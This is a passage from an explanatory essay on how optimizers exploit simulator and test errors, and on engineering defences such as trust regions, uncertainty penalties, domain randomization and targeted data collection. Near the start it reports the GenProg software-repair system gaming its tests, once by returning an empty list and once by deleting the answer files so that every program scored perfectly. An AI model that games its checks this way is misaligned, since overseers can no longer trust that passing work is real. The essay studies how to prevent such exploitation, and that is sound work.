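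If a check is exact for every candidate, S(x) equals T(x) and a stronger search has no errors to exploit. This is possible in mathematics when the property that the program checks is the goal itself. An arrangement of 593 spheres, for example, only has to meet the mathematical conditions. In engineering, exact arithmetic removes only the errors made in solving the equations, not the errors in the equations themselves. The thin-airfoil formula would still wrongly predict a lift coefficient of 4.93 at 45 degrees, however precisely it was calculated.

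Even in mathematics and programming, an exact check can test the wrong thing. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving its code, was given a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. It would even have been possible to prove formally that this version's output is always in order. The researchers also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

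In another experiment, GenProg's tests compared each program's output with the right answers, which were stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and because of how the tests handled missing files, every program then received a perfect score. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the comparison depended on files that the programs could change. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by rewriting the tests or forbidding certain behaviour.

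Georgiev and colleagues also found that the search sometimes leads to trivial solutions, which satisfy the stated conditions but are of no interest to mathematicians. Similarly, if the engineer asks only for the wing angle with the most lift between 0 and 45 degrees, an optimizer using even a perfect simulator will choose an angle near 45 degrees over one near 11, because the real lift is slightly higher there. The enormous drag at that angle doesn't affect the choice, because the engineer didn't ask for low drag.

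## Ways to keep search and validation in the same region

Engineers can limit the search to conditions where they trust the simulator, or take new measurements wherever the search goes, instead of trying to make the simulator accurate everywhere. They can also change the training so that exploiting the simulator's errors brings less reward.

### Trust regions

Engineers often have two simulators of the same system, a cheap one and a more accurate one that takes too long to run thousands of times. Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, warns that an improvement in the cheap simulator comes with no guarantee. A trust region limits how far the optimizer can rely on it between checks. The region is a neighbourhood of the current design, and its size changes as the search goes on:

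1. Run the accurate simulator on the current design, and adjust the cheap one so that its score and slope match there.
2. Use the cheap simulator to find the best design inside the region.
3. Run the accurate simulator on that design and calculate the ratio of actual to predicted improvement.
4. If the ratio is close to 1, move to the new design and widen the region. If it is positive but small, move and narrow the region. If it is negative, stay and narrow the region.

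Suppose an engineer who wants the most lift uses the unadjusted thin-airfoil formula as the fast simulator and Sheldahl and Klimas's tables as the accurate one.

| Current angle | Proposed angle | Predicted gain in lift coefficient | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 10° | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.87 | Move and widen |
| 10° | 16° | 0.66 | −0.56 | −0.85 | Stay and narrow |
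| 10° | 11° | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.36 | Move and narrow |

The search stops near 11 degrees, where the real wing's lift peaks before the stall. With the formula alone, it went to 45 degrees.

Matching the slopes in step 1 matters because a fast simulator can give the wrong direction of improvement, and shrinking the region doesn't correct that. Once the slopes match, a small enough step in a direction that improves the fast simulator's score also improves the accurate score. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues present a method of this kind in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* and prove that it converges from any starting design to a solution of the accurate problem. In *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000) applied the approach to wing sections made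 of several parts, aiming to reach the accurate simulator's solution with as little computation as possible.

The proof applies to the accurate simulator, not the real wing. If that simulator were one of those that missed the stall in the 2013 high-lift workshop, the ratio could stay close to 1 while the region widened and the search moved past the wing's real stall.

An engineer could use physical tests in place of the accurate simulator, but then every step requires a prototype. With twenty variables, measuring the slope would take about twenty more prototypes per step. The predicted gains also get smaller as the region shrinks, so measurement noise eventually hides them.

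Lam, Allaire and Willcox class trust regions as methods that look for a local optimum. The search in the table would never find the wing's second peak near 45 degrees, where lift is slightly higher. Missing that peak is fortunate here because drag is high at that angle, but in another problem the distant peak might be the best design.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A penalty leaves the search unrestricted but lowers the scores of candidates whose simulated results may be wrong. Dann and colleagues mention MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 that train a policy from a fixed set of recordings and penalize it for departing from them.

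If u(x) is an estimate of how large the model error could be for candidate x, the optimizer can maximize

S(x) − u(x)

Suppose that u(x) is never smaller than the size of the real error. If c is the candidate with the highest penalized score, then for every other candidate x,

T(c) ≥ S(c) − u(c) ≥ S(x) − u(x) ≥ T(x) − 2u(x)

If a company's proven design is worth 80 and the simulator is at most 1 point off for it, the winner is worth at least 78, even if the simulator is off by 1,000 points elsewhere. The earlier worst-case bound required the error to be small for every candidate, but this one requires that only for one good candidate, as long as u is large enough to cover the error for all the others.

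The difficulty is finding such a u. A popular method is to fit several models to the same data and use their disagreement. Suppose an engineer fits straight lines to noisy lift measurements below 10 degrees, and their slopes range from 0.105 to 0.115 per degree. At 45 degrees, their predictions differ by only 0.45, although all of them are too high by more than 3.6. If the engineer multiplies the disagreement by a weight λ and subtracts it from the average prediction, the penalized score is

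(0.11 − 0.01λ) × angle

The search still ends at 45 degrees for any λ below 11, and at 0 degrees, where the wing produces no lift, for any λ above 11. No value of λ leads the search to the peak near 11 degrees, because all the models have the same wrong form.

Comparing models with different forms can give a better warning. The two drag formulas from earlier agree at the tested speed but differ by 2,000 newtons at 50 metres per second. An engineer who fitted only one of them would not see this difference.

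The hallucination detector in *HaWMPO* (2026) is a newer version of this idea that estimates unreliability from the generated images instead of from disagreement between models. Its results were mixed and also depended on the weight of the penalty.

### Noise and randomized simulators

Another option is to make exploits less rewarding, which doesn't require knowing where they are. Muratore and colleagues write that early robotics work used minimal simulators and added random noise to the robot's sensors and motors during training so that the policy couldn't rely on small details.

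Noise works well against exploits that need precision. Suppose an ordinary gait scores 20, and an exploit of a collision fault scores 100 if two corners meet within 0.1 millimetres of a certain position, and 0 otherwise. If noise shifts the corners by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the robot triggers the fault in about 8% of attempts. The exploit then averages about 8 points, so training favours the ordinary gait.

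The same noise doesn't help with an error that covers a wide range of conditions. If the wing's angle varies randomly by a degree or so around 45 degrees, the thin-airfoil formula still predicts an average lift coefficient of 4.93.

Domain randomization also varies the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction, from one simulated attempt to the next. In the earlier example, policy A scored 10 on a rough floor and 0 on a slippery one, and policy B did the reverse. Suppose policy C scores 7 on both. Training on only one floor produces A or B, but training on both in equal proportion produces C, because A and B each average only 5.

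The engineer still has to decide how many simulators are enough. Muratore and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on the optimality gap, which is how far a policy's average performance falls short of the best possible. To estimate the gap, the engineer draws a new set of simulators, trains a new policy on them, and subtracts the candidate policy's average score on that set from the new policy's. Suppose the candidate is A and the set is a single simulator with a slippery floor. The new policy scores 10 and A scores 0, and the gap of 10 is a clear sign that A has adapted too closely to the floor it was trained on.

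On average, the estimate is never too low. If the engineer draws only one new simulator, the estimated gap for C is always 3, because a specialist can score 10 on that floor. The true gap is 0, because no policy has a better average than C. The excess is the simulation optimization bias described earlier, and it shrinks as the engineer draws more simulators.

The theory assumes that the real machine is within the range the engineer samples from. Varying friction and mass covers uncertainty about those numbers, but every sampled simulator runs the same equations and the same code. If the equations leave out air resistance, or the collision code has a fault, every version has the same error and a policy can exploit it in all of them.

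An engineer could also randomize the time step, which would disrupt an exploit that needs a foot to be at an exact depth when the program checks for contact. It wouldn't remove the false energy the Euler method adds, because a swinging limb without friction gains energy whatever the step length.

Randomization can also reduce performance. If the real floor is rough, C scores 7 on it, while A would have scored 10. The wider the range of conditions, the more performance the engineer gives up to cover conditions that never occur. Because training maximizes the average, a policy can still fail badly under a rare combination of parameters. Muratore and colleagues contrast this with robust control, in which engineers design for the worst case within known limits.

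### Testing the winner and refitting the simulator

Engineers can also let the search leave the validated region and then take measurements there. Whitman and Choset (2022), in *Learning Modular Robot Locomotion from Demonstrations*, did this for robots assembled from interchangeable legs and wheels. They first moved a robot's joints along smooth random paths and fitted a learned simulator to the resulting motion. They then repeatedly trained a policy in the simulator, ran it on the target system, and refitted the simulator with the new recordings added to the data.

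They ran each policy once as trained and again with small random disturbances. The disturbed runs gave the simulator data about nearby movements, which is useful because the next policy won't repeat the old one exactly. Their target system was itself a more detailed simulation, so they could collect new recordings easily and without risking damage to a robot.

The number of rounds depends on how widely each correction applies. If an engineer tests the wing at 45 degrees and corrects the lift formula only within 1 degree of that angle, the next search will pick an angle just below 44. Reaching the stall angle this way would take about 34 tests. If the first test instead leads the engineer to add a stall to the formula, one or two more tests may be enough. With twenty variables, corrections that apply only locally could take more tests than any company can afford.

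WoVR's refitting was one round of this cycle, and it helped. But testing only the designs that score best in the simulator mostly reveals overestimates. If the simulator underrates a good design, the search never proposes it, so no measurement corrects the error.

### Training a policy to find the simulator's errors

Dann and colleagues set out to find errors in both directions. They describe simulator training as a game in which a policy tries to make the gap between its real and simulated returns as large as possible, while the simulator's parameters change to make that gap small:

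minimize over simulators: the largest |real return − simulated return| of any policy

Computing the largest gap directly would mean comparing every policy in both the simulator and reality. The method therefore uses the bound mentioned earlier, a constant times the largest total error that a policy can encounter in reality. In one version, the constant is γL, where γ is the discount factor and L limits how much the simulated return can change per unit of distance between two situations. Suppose L is 2 points per centimetre, γ is 0.99, and no policy can encounter more than 5 centimetres of total error, with later errors discounted. Then no policy's simulated return is wrong by more than 9.9 points.

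One way to find a simulator's worst errors is to treat the search as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A policy acts in the real system, and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error. After each round, the simulator trains on the new data and its errors shrink where the policy went, so the policy can get more reward by going elsewhere.

A network called a critic estimates the simulator's error. It is trained to give higher outputs for real outcomes than for simulated ones, with a limit on how quickly its output can change between similar outcomes. Because of this limit, a prediction that is slightly wrong gives the policy a smaller reward than one that is far off.

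Dann and colleagues point out that if the critic overestimates the error in a region, the policy collects data there, which corrects the estimate. It is harder to correct the critic when it misses an error, because the policy gets no reward for visiting that region and new data may never reveal the error.

A policy rewarded only for error could also waste real trials on conditions that don't matter, such as the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over. In the policy-training experiments, the reward therefore weighted error and task success equally.

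They also prove that a version of the game approaches an equilibrium if both sides do nearly as well over time as their best fixed choice would have done. The proof requires the error to be a convex function of the simulator. This holds when averaging the predictions of different simulators, but generally not when adjusting the weights of a neural network, so the experiments have to show whether the method works in practice.

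### The narrow passage and the five simulated machines

The simplest experiment takes place in a unit square. An agent starts on the left and has to reach the right side through a 0.1-wide gap in a wall. Wind in front of the gap and inside it pushes the agent down by 0.05 per step, so an agent that aims straight along the middle of the gap is at its lower edge after one step in the wind.

The first simulator trained on random movements from random starting points, so it had little data about the gap. The critic correctly found large errors at the wall and in the windy passage. The next rounds collected data mostly in front of the gap, and the final simulator predicted the downward push. Dann and colleagues present this as an illustration and suggest that a simulator trained only on random data would probably miss the wind.

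Next, they measured accuracy on five simulated machines. In the initial training data, they deliberately included too few examples of sensitive conditions, such as contact with the ground, joints at their limits and turbulent drag. They then tested the simulators across all conditions and separately on the sensitive ones.

| Machine | Error over all conditions, standard training | Error over all conditions, new method | Error in sensitive conditions, standard training | Error in sensitive conditions, new method |
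| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The error in sensitive conditions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, the error over all conditions rose by more than a third, because the simulator became less accurate in ordinary conditions as it improved in sensitive ones. An engineer who judged the pendulum simulators by their overall error would have chosen the one with twice the error in sensitive conditions.

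These figures probably overstate the benefit of looking for errors. The standard simulators trained only on the initial, biased data, while the new method also collected more. Some of the improvement might have come from simply having more data, even if it had been collected at random. The figures are also averages within each set of conditions, so they don't bound the worst error, which is the one a strong search could exploit.

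Focusing too heavily on errors made the results worse. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the error in sensitive conditions was 0.077 when new examples could count at most three times as much as ordinary ones. Raising the limit to ten times increased the error to 0.119 and made it vary more between runs. Standard training gave an error of 0.140.

### Policies trained only in the improved simulator

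A more direct test is whether policies trained in the simulator work outside it. Dann and colleagues used each method to collect a million steps from the target system, then trained a new policy entirely in the resulting simulator. In the comparison method, a policy trained only for task reward collected the data.

The experiments used four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum, and reaching for a target with an arm. With the new method, policies came close to the best possible performance on all four. With the comparison method, they achieved nothing useful on three.

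This comparison is fairer than the previous one because both methods collected the same number of steps. It also suggests that recordings of a policy attempting the task aren't enough, even when that policy learns in the target system. The recordings may contain few of the mistakes and unusual movements that a new policy produces in the simulator.

The game seems to have helped mainly by determining which data to collect. For the final simulators, Dann and colleagues used a standard method to fit a separate model to the collected data. They didn't compare their approach with the simpler cycle of testing the simulator's current winner and refitting. That cycle also collects data where the search goes, so it would be the most informative comparison.

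The method needs a lot of access to the real system. The accuracy tests assumed that the researchers could put the machine in any state and try any action, which is easy in software but usually impossible with hardware. In the policy tests, the "real" system was itself a simulator. Each attempt lasted at most 200 steps, so a million steps is at least 5,000 attempts. A physical robot that takes 20 steps per second would have to move continuously for about 14 hours to complete a million steps, plus the time to reset it after each attempt.

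The robot would spend much of that time in the conditions its engineers understand least, such as hard contacts and joints at their limits. Mixing in the task reward reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Dann and colleagues suggest that someone with only a fixed set of recordings could give more weight to the important ones, but they didn't test this, and reweighting can't supply data about conditions nobody recorded.

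### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, accept that the simulator is wrong and use it in a way that makes its error cancel. Suppose a policy averages 60 points in 20 real trials. A simulator that starts from the same 20 positions gives an average of 92, and over 10,000 typical starting positions it gives 95. The 20 positions were therefore about 3 points harder than usual, and the corrected estimate of the real average is

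60 − (92 − 95) = 63

The simulator is far too optimistic, but this bias appears in both simulated averages, so it cancels out. In the standard version of this calculation, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.9, 20 real trials are about as informative as 105 without the simulator.

Hemo and colleagues apply this idea to the network that estimates how good each action is. They prove that, on average, the network's updates go in the same direction as with real data alone. This requires knowing how much more often each combination of situation and action occurs in reality than in the simulator, which is hard to estimate when the two differ greatly. On benchmark tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, their method matched or outperformed the usual practice of mixing real and simulated data.

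The method protects against exploits because each policy needs its own real data. For the same reason, it can't support a search through a million candidates when the company can afford real trials for only ten. The estimates also contain random error, so the policy with the highest estimate tends to perform worse than estimated, as Smith and Winkler describe.

### What restriction costs

Trust regions and penalties reject candidates whose simulated scores are uncertain, so they miss some real improvements. Quantilizers have the same drawback. Suppose that among the high-scoring designs outside the validated region, one in ten is truly 30 points better than the company's current product and the others are 50 points worse. Adopting one untested would lose 42 points on average, so a company that can't test them should stay inside the region.

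The company would need ten tests on average to find a good design. If each test costs the equivalent of 2 points, the total is 20 points and the company comes out 10 points ahead. Above 3 points per test, staying inside the region is better. Restriction therefore makes most sense when tests are expensive or dangerous.

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) examines a similar choice for a business whose customers change after it calibrates its simulator. A shop that always orders the same stock and sells out doesn't learn whether it could have sold more. If it refits its simulator only to these sales, it may never discover that a larger order would be better.

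They prove that if demand drifts steadily at an untried order size, the total loss can grow with the square of time. If the shop loses $1 in the first week, $2 in the second and so on, it has lost $55 after ten weeks and $5,050 after a hundred. They also show that testing for a change can't be free, because every trial of a worse order costs money if the market hasn't changed.

One compromise is a limited experiment, in which a sample of shops tries other orders at random for a fixed period, with a budget set by the simulator's estimate of the loss. In a simulation of vending machines, no strategy gained more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, refitting the simulator to ordinary sales did best if the shift had changed which order was best. When demand had shifted at many machines, strategies that included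 experiments did best in most scenarios.

An engineer could set a similar budget for designs outside the validated region, but it would limit only the loss that the simulator predicts, and the simulator may be badly wrong about those designs. A mistake with an aircraft could also kill people, which is far more serious than unsold snacks in a vending machine.

### Checking a suspicious winner

Engineers can examine a winning candidate before they build it, whichever method produced it. Rerunning it with a finer time step takes little compute. In the earlier example, the energy of a limb swinging ten times per second grew 51-fold each second with a time step of one millisecond. With half a millisecond, it would grow about 7-fold. Such a large change shows that the score depends on the time step and not on the design. The policy should still issue commands at the same rate in the rerun, or it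 may fail for an unrelated reason.

A finer step can't reveal errors in the equations themselves, such as the missing stall in the lift formula. A finer grid also doesn't reveal the checkerboard's false stiffness when the optimizer's design is made of the same squares that the simulator uses.

An energy balance compares the energy entering a system with the energy that leaves or remains. A simulated 2-kilogram creature that rises 5 metres gains 98 joules of potential energy. If its joints supplied only 12, the simulator created the rest. The same check would have exposed Feldt's braking software, because a 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second has 36 million joules of kinetic energy, and a brake that exerts no force can't remove any of it.

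But many errors don't violate the conservation of energy. A simulator that gives a tyre too much grip can balance its energy and still predict an impossible cornering speed. An energy check can also fail to detect a brief fault if the simulator loses about as much energy elsewhere as the fault adds.

A second simulator helps most if different people wrote it with different methods. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit in each simulator and the two sets of exploits are independent. Then only one candidate in 100 million exploits both, and a random search through a million candidates has about a 1% chance of including one. Real simulators are rarely that independent, because they often share turbulence models, measured constants or the drawing of the aircraft. In the 2013 workshop, different programs gave the same wrong prediction about the stall because their users had left out the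 same slat brackets.

A physical test is the only one of these checks that compares the candidate with reality, but it covers only the conditions tested. A small wind tunnel model can stall at a different angle from the full-sized wing because its Reynolds number is lower. Rare failures are also easy to miss in a few trials. A robot that falls in one attempt out of twenty has an 86% chance of completing three trials without a fall.

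All these checks weaken when engineers use them repeatedly to choose a winner. Suppose a check catches 95% of exploits, and engineers respond to each failure by submitting the next-best candidate. If the first twenty candidates are all exploits and the check's errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. This happens faster if someone adds the check to the optimizer's score, because the search then selects for candidates that pass it. Engineers can avoid this by keeping at least one check out of the search and using it only a few times, on the final candidates.
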